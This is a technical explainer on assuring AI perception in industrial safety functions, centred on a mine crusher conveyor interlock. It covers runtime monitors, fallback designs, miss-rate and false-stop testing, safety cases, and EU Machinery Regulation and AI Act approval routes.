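A monitor that has to detect obstacles is more limited. An earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and conventional software. It guarantees detection only if an obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *x* is the distance and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This minimum height increases with distance, so the guarantee may not cover someone lying on the ground. The design's only override is a full stop, which suits a conveyor but not a process that becomes dangerous when it stops.

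In a fallback architecture, the AI controls the process until a monitor flags input unlike the AI's training data, and a conventional controller then takes over. This fails if the monitor misclassifies unfamiliar input as familiar, because the conventional controller does not take over. Marszal objects to standby controllers for the same reason. The backup takes over only if the system detects the fault in the main controller, so the two are not independent under IEC 61511.

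A human backstop is even weaker when the hazard develops quickly. In Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024), researcher Marea de Koning says relying on human intervention is impractical in autonomous machinery. People supervising automation become bored or confused, or lose track of the situation.

The fallback must also meet the target by itself. If the crusher camera reports that it can't interpret the scene, the scanner is still working, but its PFD of 0.01 is ten times the target. The site should therefore stop the belt rather than run it with only the scanner.

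### Two studies of AI with a safety net

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a runtime monitor on a neural network that detected pedestrians in a driving simulator. The monitor enforced a single rule that once the network had classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it had to keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians.

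In 31 of the difficult runs, the network broke the rule without signalling a problem, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare hid a pedestrian from the network for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking had vanished. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that, with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

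The two misses matter more for the crusher than the 29 catches. In both, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover wrong labels. The rule could also miss a person whom the network never recognises at all, which is the failure the site most needs to catch. The detection rate of 93.5% also somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because Yang and Wang used the same rule to define a failure and to program the monitor.

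The hydrogen system developed by Flehmig and colleagues relies on a separate safety function instead. Seven small neural networks estimate the size of a leak from its first ten seconds. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts where the gas will spread and estimates the uncertainty of that forecast. The researchers trained and tested the system on 22 physical and 10 simulated releases in a 5.8-metre channel with 29 sensors.

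When the researchers supplied the true leak rate, the forecast concentration was wrong by 1.8 percentage points on average. With the networks' own estimates, the error rose to 2.5 points. Flehmig and colleagues consider the increase acceptable and compare the error with the sensors' accuracy of one point. But hydrogen can burn at a concentration of 4%, and an error of 2.5 points is large compared with that threshold. The networks also badly underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, for which they had little training data, so the forecast would be too low in the most dangerous leaks.

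The conventional shutdown would still trip at 4%, because it does not use the forecast. The design also includes a guard that rejects faulty sensor data and a monitor that flags unfamiliar input, but neither has a concrete implementation yet. The results therefore cover only the forecast's accuracy, and the case for the safety net is based only on its design.

### Guarding the AI or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby favour what they call the dependability perspective, which puts as little trust as possible in the AI and protects people with simpler guards that engineers can understand almost completely. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to gather enough evidence about the AI itself to justify trusting it.

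Their main argument concerns the limits of testing. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the best prediction is an even chance of another *n* hours without failure. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft system fails at most once in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. Engineers don't need such tests for conventional software because they understand the design and are already fairly confident that it has no dangerous faults, but they don't have that understanding or confidence with a neural network.

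A guard can also be much simpler than the system it guards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that a few measurements can be enough to define the safe limits of a reactor core, as Markussen and colleagues say of petroleum plants. They describe relying on adjustments to the AI model itself as "the fox guarding the henhouse." Of the eight architectures in their 2024 report, they consider only the four with a conventionally engineered backup to be assured.

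The weakness of this approach is that many hazards are hard to detect without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that conventional guards may intervene crudely, raise false alarms or miss some hazards. A guard that checks the AI's actions against the AI's own view of its surroundings can't protect a pedestrian the AI has failed to detect. For such cases they accept that some trust in AI is unavoidable and propose layers of protection, as in a nuclear plant. An AI safety function would deal with most problems early and gently, and the conventional backup would rarely act.

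*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts with the safety target for an aircraft's emergency braking system and derives how well the system's learned component must perform. The braking system has a single channel, so a fault in any part disables the whole system, and the learned component must meet stricter requirements than it would with a backup. The paper leaves robust validation of the method to future work. Even if the method is sound, it only sets the requirement, and developers would still have to show that their network meets it.

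The case for guarding is stronger wherever a conventional sensor can detect the hazard, as it can at the crusher. Even there, the site still needs evidence about the AI because it relies on the camera for a factor of ten. That is far easier to test than relying on the camera for the whole factor of 1,000.

The site still has to deal with the dust. It could lower the scanner function's PFD to about 0.0033, which would meet the target even if the camera failed in 30% of the scanner's failures. Or it could add a conventional dust sensor that stops the belt when the air becomes too dusty. If that sensor worked nine times out of ten when dust would otherwise blind both devices, the combined PFD would fall to just under 0.001, but stopping the belt would reduce production on dusty days.

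## Testing whether the AI recognises the danger

The crusher site needs its camera to miss no more than one person in ten. A supplier may instead quote accuracy, the share of test images that the network classified correctly. A network can have high accuracy and still miss too many people, so the site has to measure the miss rate under the conditions in which people actually approach the belt.

### Why accuracy is not a PFD

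*MonitorVLM* (2025) describes a model for detecting breaches of safety rules at mines. Its accuracy was 88.18% on 2,055 test samples. The model missed 148 of the 1,422 samples that showed a breach (10.4%) and wrongly flagged 95 of the 633 that showed none (15%). Accuracy combines these two error rates, so it depends on how many of the test samples show a breach. If only one sample in a hundred did, a model that never reported anything would be 99% accurate but would miss every breach.

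A miss rate per image isn't a PFD either, because a demand is an event. When someone walks up to the belt, the camera makes ten decisions a second and gets many chances to detect them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* works out what this means for a network that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety target allows the system to miss a sign on at most 0.0002 of taxi operations. The camera takes 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. If the network misses each image with probability *q*, independently of the others, the system fails when it misses seven or more:

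P(failure) = Σ C(12, *k*) *q*ᵏ (1 − *q*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 7 to 12

With *q* = 0.1 this comes to about 0.00005, well inside the target, so a network that misses one image in ten seems good enough.

The calculation treats the 12 images as independent, but successive video images are correlated. A sign half hidden in one image is still half hidden a fraction of a second later. In the extreme case, the network detects a given sign in all 12 images or in none, and the system fails on 10% of taxi operations, 500 times the target. The paper acknowledges this correlation and assumes independence only to set the requirement. It says developers must not assume independence when they check whether the network meets that requirement. A site should also avoid that assumption when testing, and score each entry as a whole.

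Some critics object to giving AI a failure rate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that risk methods from hardware engineering do not suit AI. Those methods assume that parts fail at random, at rates engineers have measured, whereas software fails systematically. Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and says that trying to do so does not help engineers find the design faults that cause software to fail.

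A miss rate can be meaningful even though a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, because chance enters through the images that arrive. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* therefore defines the failure probability as the combined frequency of all the inputs the network gets wrong. The figure applies to a network at a particular site, so it changes if the site gets dustier, even if the software stays the same.

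### Specifying the operating conditions

Khlaaf's own remedy is to define the conditions first. Developers of automated vehicles call such a definition an operational design domain, a description of the specific conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. For the crusher camera, it could look like this:

| Condition | Range the camera must handle |
|---|---|
| Dust | Clear air up to the density at which the site stops the belt anyway |
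| Light | Daylight, floodlights, floodlights with one lamp out, low sun shining into the lens |
| Posture | Walking, running, crouching, kneeling, lying on the belt |
| Clothing | Clean high-visibility vest, dusty coat, reflective strips, dark overalls |
| Occlusion | Whole body visible, down to only a head and one arm |

Clothing belongs on the list because its effects are hard to predict. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes track tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Three cars with automatic emergency braking drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing in the dark. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing, two of the cars did not slow under any lighting. The third avoided the dummy in every run but one. AASHTO Journal's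 *AAA* reports later tests by the motoring organisation AAA, in which the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The cars' sensors differ from the crusher's, but mine crews wear similar clothing every day.

More light doesn't always help. One of the IIHS cars slowed by 95% for a dummy in white when the crossing had 10 lux of light, but by only 62% at 20 lux. So a site that tests in the dark and in full light can't assume that the camera will do at least as well at light levels in between.

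Evidence from other datasets conflicts on whether people are harder to detect in low light. Essien and Frimpong (2026), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary and Fine-Tuned Object Detectors*, tested eight networks on images from a coal mine. At best, a network found 80.2% of miners in the brightest images and 94.5% in the darkest. Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, found the opposite in driving footage. On a measure that combines finding road users with locating them, an ordinary camera detector scored 39.7 out of 100 in well-lit frames and 21.3 in low light. It did even worse with fast movement, finding only 11–19% of medium-sized objects that moved more than 20 pixels between frames. This is a reason to include running in the crusher test.

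Unusual postures cause errors when the training images contain too few of them. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario* (2025) presents 7,049 images, collected with a robot dog, of miners in postures likely in an emergency. It attributes some of its networks' errors to some postures appearing less often than others, and calls for more images of the rarer ones.

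A mine may still be easier to specify than a public road. Bissonette and Sbai make this case for NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, in *Evaluation of Models for Interaction Probability in Autonomous Monitor and Control Environments*. They argue that a mine contains a limited number of known objects, so engineers can thoroughly validate a recognition model before using it. They would use AI to identify objects but keep it out of real-time risk decisions. The crusher site can list every worker and vehicle, but their appearance can still vary widely. The IIHS dummy was one known object on one track, and changing its clothes was enough to make two cars fail.

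### Building the test set and keeping it separate

A test overstates performance if the network has already trained on nearly the same images. This happens easily with video, because a random split puts nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets. Essien and Frimpong avoided this by grouping images from the same source sequence and assigning each whole group to training, validation or testing. Their test set had 3,139 images. The full collection had 244 groups containing miners, so if the groups were of similar size, the test images came from only about two dozen sequences. The number of sequences is a better guide than the number of images to how much independent evidence the test contains.

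The test data also needs to show different people from the data used to develop the system. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, calibrated their system on the first half of each recording and evaluated it on the second half, using only pedestrians who had not appeared in the first. The equivalent at the crusher is to test on days and people that were not in the data used to train or calibrate the network.

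The site also needs a separate validation set for choosing settings, such as how confident the network must be before it stops the belt. Someone other than the developers should hold the final test set. If the network fails the final test and the developers retrain it on the images it got wrong, those images become training data. The site then needs new images for the next test, as it does after any update.

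Bissonette and Sbai propose testing in stages, from simulation through small-scale laboratory trials and a "sandbox" to full-scale tests with industry partners. For the crusher, simulation is useful for testing conditions that would be dangerous or slow to arrange, such as a person lying on a moving belt. It can't replace tests at the site, because simulated dust may not scatter light the way real dust does.

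### What published tests have measured

Essien and Frimpong give the most direct recent figures for detecting people in a mine. The four networks they retrained on mine images missed 12–15% of miners. Four general-purpose networks, which identify objects from a written description without retraining, missed 50–70%. Both ranges are for single images, and a detection counted only if the network's box substantially overlapped the person, which an interlock might not need. The test excluded every image without a miner, so it didn't measure how often the networks would stop a belt when no one was there.

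*Robust Range-Doppler Acoustic Feature Fusion for Unauthorised Personnel Crossing Detection* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the crusher's problem. The team built a conveyor in a mock mine tunnel and recorded 200 staged crossings and 300 other samples, including empty scenes and people who approached without crossing. A low-light camera detected 76.5% of crossings. An infrared beam did not reliably distinguish people walking alongside the belt from people crossing it, and only 68.2% of its alarms were correct.

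Yin and colleagues' own detector, which uses sound echoes to measure a person's distance and speed, was 93.8% accurate. They also report an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms in one number, of 93.5%. An accuracy of 93.8% means 31 errors in 500. If the F1 score covered only the 200 crossings, it could not exceed 92.8% with that many errors, so it is probably an average over crossings and non-crossings. A buyer should ask for the raw counts to remove the doubt. For laboratory safety reasons, they could not test with coal dust, so their results don't cover the condition of most concern at the crusher site.

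*Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) scores whole video clips, which is closer to scoring demands. Its system looks for workers standing under a crane's load in synthetic video. The system missed some cases because the crane's hook was out of sight, so it did not recognise the load as hanging.

| Test | Unit counted | Missed |
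|---|---|---|
| Essien and Frimpong, retrained networks | Miners in single images | 12–15% |
| Essien and Frimpong, general-purpose networks | Miners in single images | 50–70% |
| Yin and colleagues, low-light camera | Staged conveyor crossings | 23.5% |
| *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* | Unsafe video clips | 14.8% |
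| *MonitorVLM* | Samples showing a breach | 10.4% |

Every rate in the table is above the crusher's 10% limit, though the units differ and none of the tests measured an installed interlock. A camera that watches one fixed zone may do better than a general detector, but the site should not assume so without testing it.

### Timing the whole chain

Detecting a person is useful only if the machine stops before they reach it. In *Safety controls for the use of mobile plant, vehicles, and machinery*, a review for the Australian regulator SafeWork NSW, Wijekulasuriya (2026) notes that sensors must allow for the machine's stopping time and how fast a worker crosses their path. Wijekulasuriya also describes a camera system that detected people entering a danger zone around high-voltage equipment. It was 95% accurate in simple daytime scenes and responded in 150 milliseconds on average, but gave more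 false alarms at night and in rain.

Suppose the crusher camera takes up to 0.1 seconds to capture the next image, and its network also takes 0.15 seconds to process it. The controller and contactor take another 0.1 seconds, and the loaded belt needs 1.5 seconds to stop, for a total of up to 1.85 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.85 × 1.6 = 2.96 metres in that time, so the danger zone has to begin at least 3 metres from the belt. Most of that distance comes from the braking time, and a network twice as fast would reduce it by only 12 centimetres.

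The site should use the longest times it measures, because slow responses don't show up in an average. It should also count late detections as misses. Taiwo and Ekechi treat a dangerous event as detected if their system orders a stop at any point during it. That definition is too lenient for the crusher, where a network might not recognise someone until they are already climbing onto the belt.

Nobody should have to risk injury to supply this evidence. People can walk into the zone with the motor isolated while a recorder measures how long the contactor takes to open. The site can measure the stopping time separately, with a loaded belt and nobody nearby, and add the two times. Dummies can stand in for people on a moving belt, provided the site has checked that the network responds to them as it does to people.

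### How many entries the test needs

If the camera misses a person with probability *p*, it detects all of *n* independent entries with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The site wants a perfect score to be unlikely if the camera is no better than the limit. Setting the probability at 5% gives (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives the size of the test:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The results below are rounded up to whole entries.

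| Miss rate to rule out | Entries needed, with no misses | Years of real entries | Days of staging at 30 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 58 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 598 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 5,990 | 100 |

With one real entry every two years, the site would wait 58 years for 29 of them, so it has to stage entries instead. Testing the camera against the whole target of one failure in a thousand would take about a hundred times as many entries.

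The 95% confidence means that a camera that misses one person in ten would pass only about 5% of the time, not that a camera that has passed has a 95% chance of being good enough. A good camera can also fail. One that misses 5% of people, half the limit, would complete 29 entries without a miss only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). The site can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand to allow one miss in 46 entries, which gives the same confidence. It can't simply repeat a failed test, because a camera with a 10% miss rate has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

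The formula assumes the entries are independent. If the same person in the same coat walks the same path 29 times, the site has tested little more than one entry. Different people should enter on different days, by different routes and at different speeds.

The test entries must also represent real ones. Suppose half of real entries happen in dust, because people go to the belt to clear blockages and the clearing stirs up dust. A camera that misses 40% of people in dust and 1% in clear air then misses 20.5% overall (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.01), twice the limit. Yet if all 29 test entries were in clear air, it would have a 75% chance of detecting every one and passing (0.99²⁹ = 0.75).

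Even a test with the right mix of conditions gives only an average miss rate. The camera matters most when the scanner has already failed, and dust makes that more likely, so the site should require a miss rate below 0.1 in dust alone. Testing each of the five conditions in the specification at its most difficult setting, with 29 entries per condition, takes 145 entries, or about five days. Conditions also combine, for example when a man in a dusty coat crouches in the dark. If each condition is either easy or hard, there are 32 combinations, and testing them all takes 928 entries, or about a month. A site that can't spend a month on testing should start with the combinations that occur when people clear a blockage.

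*From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning* (2026) shows that a perfect score may establish little. A rule-based monitor for underground mines detected all 65 hazard scenarios that its rules covered. By the same formula, 65 successes rule out a miss rate above 4.5% if the scenarios were independent and representative. But the researchers had constructed the scenarios, and another 50 involved hazards that the rules did not cover. The monitor missed 43% of all 115 scenarios.

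The test may need to be far larger if the site wants to estimate the miss rate closely. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* calculates that 26,393 independent samples are needed to estimate its sign detector's miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points, with a 0.1% chance of a larger error. The paper calls this figure pessimistic because the method makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. A zero-failure test needs far fewer trials because it only checks whether the miss rate is below a limit.

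### False stops and the threshold

The camera makes ten decisions a second, or about 315 million a year if the belt runs continuously. If it raises a false alarm on one decision in ten million, and each one stops the belt, the site gets about 31.5 false stops a year. Real entries average one every two years, so over 98% of stops are false (31.5 out of 32). This gives the crew a reason to distrust or disable the camera, even though its error rate per image is tiny.

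Published false-alarm figures don't carry over to the site, because real crossings made up 40% of the samples in the tunnel test by Yin and colleagues, while almost every image at the crusher shows an empty zone. A few thousand test images are also too few to measure an error rate of one in ten million. The site has to count false stops per month of operation. This also accounts for correlated errors, since if the network misclassifies a flapping tarpaulin for a whole minute, it makes 600 wrong decisions but causes only one stop.

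False stops are easier to measure than misses, because the camera can monitor the belt for weeks without being able to stop it. The zero-failure reasoning applies here too. If false stops occur at random, *T* years without one rule out a rate above about 3/*T* a year, with 95% confidence. The site would need about 34 days without a false stop to rule out a rate above 32 a year, and three years to rule out a rate above one a year. The recording should cover rain, night shifts and low winter sun.

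A network usually gives a confidence score, and the site chooses the threshold at which the belt stops. A lower threshold catches more people but causes more false stops. If lowering the threshold halved the crusher camera's misses but raised false alarms to one in a million decisions, the site would have about 315 false stops a year. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a monitor with a very low threshold. Its neural network stops a factory robot if it predicts that objects occupy more than 0.1% of the zone around the work area, and slows the robot to 70% of normal speed if objects are only in an outer zone. The paper calls the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

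Taiwo and Ekechi measured a similar trade-off by placing simulated robots in real video of pedestrians. In one scene, a robot that stopped when the system estimated that someone was within half a metre missed 40.6% of dangerous moments and stood still unnecessarily for 1.1% of the time. Adding a margin for uncertainty about the person's position cut the misses to 15.1% but raised unnecessary stopping to 11.7%. The margin could not eliminate the misses, because the detector found only 43% of the people in that scene and no stopping rule can respond to people who are not detected.

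The crusher site should therefore first set the threshold by the miss rate and then count the false stops. If there are too many, better lighting, a second viewpoint or more training images may reduce them without increasing the misses. Requiring two detections in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but it would delay each stop by a tenth of a second, so the danger zone would have to grow by 16 centimetres. The site has to settle all of this before the staged entries begin, because 29 successes are evidence only for the settings used in those tests.

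## Approving the interlock before use

After a camera passes its staged entries, someone must still approve it before it can stop the belt and the crew can rely on it. Several parties give approvals, and each examines something different: the device, the whole system from camera to brake, the quality of the engineering, or the risk at this particular crusher.

### Who approves what

| Who | What they approve at the crusher | What their approval leaves open |
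|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The camera meets the legal and technical requirements for its stated use | Whether the site matches that use |
| Notified body, where the law requires one | The manufacturer's design or quality system meets the legal requirements | How anyone installs the camera |
| Integrator | The sensors, controller, contactors and brake work together and stop the belt in time | Whether the site chose the right target |
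| Independent functional safety assessor | The evidence supports the claimed reliability | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Duty holder | People may work beside the belt with this protection | Design faults that site tests don't reveal |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. The duty holder is the person or company legally responsible for safety at the site.

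Even if the camera's certificate is sound, the integrator could start the danger zone 2 metres from the belt instead of 3, and someone walking in could reach the belt while it was still moving. An integrator who measured correctly might not know that the crew clears blockages every month. The duty holder should know that, but can't see gaps in the network's training images. An assessor can find that a calculation ignores dust, but has no authority to accept a risk on behalf of the people exposed to it.

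The rules on independence also separate assessors from the people whose work they assess. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a notified body can't design, supply, install, own, use or maintain the machinery it assesses, or act as a consultant on it. Its assessors' pay can't depend on how many assessments they do or on the results.

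In the European Union, the manufacturer is solely responsible for conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a product meets the legal requirements, even when a notified body is involved. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The Machinery Regulation has no separate category for integrators, but a company that joins several machines so that they work as a whole can become the manufacturer of the combined machine. A mine that builds a camera system for its own use is also a manufacturer.

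### The site senior executive in Queensland

Mining law often specifies who must make the final decision. Under Queensland's Mining and Quarrying Safety and Health Act 1999, which covers metal mines and quarries, the operator appoints a site senior executive, the most senior person at or near the mine with responsibility for it. The executive must set up a safety and health management system and keep risk at an acceptable level.

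The Act also places duties on those who design, make and supply equipment, and one person's duty doesn't relieve anyone else of theirs. If the crusher were in Queensland, the camera's certificate could support the executive's decision but couldn't replace it. Underground coal mines, which come under a separate Act, also need appointed managers for electrical and mechanical engineering. An interlock that runs from a camera through a contactor to a brake would concern both managers.

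A site senior executive is unlikely to be a specialist in neural networks, and so needs someone to explain how the certificates and test reports together show that the interlock will stop the belt.

### A safety case for the conveyor

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its author breaks a main claim into smaller claims and explains why these are enough to establish it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results. The author also lists what the site assumes to be true without proof.

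The main claim for the conveyor is that the belt fails to stop in time on no more than one entry in a thousand. The scanner, the camera and the newly added dust sensor can each stop the belt.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner function fails on at most 1 entry in 100 | Fault rates, proof tests and trials in dust | Technicians test it every year, and the test exposes hidden faults |
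| The camera misses at most 1 person in 10 | 29 staged entries without a miss in each difficult condition | Staged entries resemble real ones |
| The two devices rarely fail together | Separate contactors, and trials of the dust sensor | No other common cause matters |
| The belt stops before anyone reaches it | A measured total of 1.85 seconds and a 3-metre zone | People approach at 1.6 metres a second or less |
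| One person enters every two years | Site records and interviews with the crew | Working habits stay the same |

Writing down the assumptions can expose conflicts between them. The camera's operating conditions include people running, but the zone is sized only for people walking. Someone running at 3 metres a second covers 5.55 metres in 1.85 seconds, so the site would need a larger zone or a barrier that stops people from running straight in.

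The camera claim needs particular care because, as Adelard argues, the training images serve as the network's specification. In an ordinary safety case, engineers can argue that software is safe because it meets a specification they have reviewed. Here the author also has to argue that the images cover the people and conditions at the crusher. The 29 staged entries alone can't establish this, because the people who planned them may have overlooked the same conditions as the people who collected the training images.

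An assessor would probably press hardest on joint failure. The site estimated that dust would blind both devices on about one entry in 450, or 0.0022 of entries. If the dust sensor works nine times in ten, 0.00022 remain. The scanner's other failures affect about 0.0078 of entries, and the camera misses one person in ten of those:

0.00022 + 0.0078 × 0.1 = 0.001

This leaves no margin below the target. If the dust sensor worked 85% of the time instead of 90%, the total would rise to about 0.0011. A shared brake that failed once in 10,000 demands would have the same effect, even if every other estimate were right.

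The assessor would also ask how the site knows the dust sensor works nine times in ten. Normal operation won't show this, because people rarely enter in dust thick enough to blind both devices. The site could create such dust artificially, with the belt isolated, and check that the sensor responds. As with the staged entries, 29 independent successes would be enough, provided the artificial dust behaves like the dust from the crusher.

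The site could also test the scanner twice a year instead of once. If all the scanner's other failures come from hidden faults that the tests expose, this would halve them and reduce the total to about 0.0006, leaving some room for the brake and for errors in the estimates.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt that could overturn a claim a "defeater". They want people writing a safety case to look for defeaters themselves and record how they resolved each one. The site senior executive can then see the best argument against the design before signing. A safety case written only to obtain approval is more likely to leave that argument out.

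### Functional safety or system safety

People in mining disagree about whether functional safety is enough for autonomous equipment. In 2020 the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, published a guideline on applying functional safety to autonomous systems. Its 2021 white paper covers system safety, a broader approach that also includes how people, procedures, software and machines interact.

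The argument for the broader approach is that people can be hurt even when every component works as designed. In 2014, an autonomous haul truck and a manned water cart collided at a mine in Western Australia. The truck was following its assigned route, but the driver of the water cart did not know it was about to turn across the road. More reliable sensors or brakes would not have given the driver that information.

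The crusher could have a similar problem. If people began entering the zone every month and the protection still failed on one entry in a thousand, the expected rate would be 0.0024 deaths a year, 24 times the target. Entries might become that frequent because a production manager decided to crush wetter rock, which blocks the crusher more often.

Defenders of functional safety can reply that its standards already require a hazard analysis, including demand rates and human error, so an engineer who ignored the monthly entries would be applying the standards badly. Functional safety also gives an assessor a definite claim that tests could disprove, such as "the function fails on no more than one demand in a hundred", whereas a broad review of how people and machines interact may have no clear criterion for failing a design.

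Much of this disagreement is about who looks for hazards outside the control system. Functional safety works well once someone has identified the hazard and specified the function that should control it, but it is less suited to finding hazards that arise from road layouts, shift patterns or another department's software. The conveyor needs both a functional safety assessment of the stop and a wider review of why people approach the belt. The case for the wider approach is stronger for a fleet of autonomous trucks, where traffic and communication cause more of the danger.

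### The European approval routes

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers complete machines and safety components sold separately, including software. It does not cover mine winding gear, the hoists that carry people and ore up a shaft.

The European Union sets three levels of assessment:

- For products on a strict list (Part A of the Regulation's Annex I), a notified body must take part. It can examine a representative product, approve the manufacturer's full quality system or verify a single unit.
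- For products on a more flexible list (Part B), manufacturers can assess their own work, but only if they follow harmonised standards, or official common specifications, that are specific to that kind of product and cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise they need a notified body.
- For all other products, manufacturers assess their own work.

Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has formally recognised as a way to meet the law. An ordinary belt conveyor is on neither list. The strict list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. For such a machine, the third-party assessment covers only the built-in system. If a notified body has already assessed the component separately, the machine's manufacturer does not have to repeat that assessment just because the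 machine contains it.

### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The crusher camera's network is frozen, meaning it does not learn in service. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether a frozen network belongs on the strict list.

A network with fixed parameters does not seem to be "self-evolving" in the ordinary sense, since it does not evolve by itself. In the Regulation's introductory recitals, the European Union also excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the third-party requirement. The Regulation's list of typical safety components has separate entries for safety software and self-evolving components, which suggests that lawmakers did not regard all safety software as self-evolving.

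The same recitals also support a broader reading. The exclusion applies to software that is both incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", but nobody programmed the camera's rule for recognising a person. The reasons for third-party assessment include opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network has both. If the purpose is independent examination of software whose behaviour comes from data, it makes little difference whether the learning has ended or continues.

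Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broader reading in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*. It accepts that most machine-learning systems have fixed parameters once in service, but thinks the Regulation concerns what a system can do as well as when it learns. It says that even pre-trained models may be covered if they adapt their behaviour during operation. This leaves open whether responding differently to different images counts as adapting. Intertek sells assessment services, so a broad reading would suit its business.

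Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which tracks the European Commission's work on its guide, reports that as of 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four approved chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The group of editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Even when finished, the guide will not be legally binding.

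For now, the crusher camera's manufacturer would probably need a notified body whichever list the camera is on. If the camera is not on the strict list, it would be on the flexible one, which includes protective devices designed to detect people. The manufacturer could then avoid a notified body only by following suitable standards that cover every relevant requirement. Harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks in Europe.

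The difference matters more for products on neither list. Suppose a frozen network monitors the sound of the conveyor's bearings and stops the belt before an overheated one can start a fire. It does not detect people. Under the narrow reading, its manufacturer could assess it itself, unless it counts as a logic unit for safety functions, which is another category on the flexible list. Under the broad reading, it would need a notified body.

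The same question affects whether such a product is high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires third-party assessment. One example of a safety component in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops the robot. The Commission reads the third-party condition as covering products on both lists, even where a manufacturer may choose self-assessment. On that reading, the crusher camera is high-risk with or without the "self-evolving" label, while the bearing monitor's status could depend on it. The guidelines are a consultation draft, and the Commission wrote them before the EU changed the law in July 2026.

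### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, made that change. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Manufacturers of Section A products must follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly. For Section B products, most of the AI Act doesn't apply, and the requirements come through the law for that sector.

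The Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a form of secondary law adopted under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy, logging and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

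The main argument for the change is that a manufacturer of a machine with an AI safety system would otherwise have had to apply two laws to the same product. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. A single set of rules could also improve safety, since the AI's miss rate means little unless the machine's stopping time is also known. The European Union requires the delegated acts to provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

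Ståhl and Romani (2026), both officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves workers' safeguards unsettled. They describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but does not recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes. Nobody has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani want responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology, and fear that it will otherwise fall on the driver.

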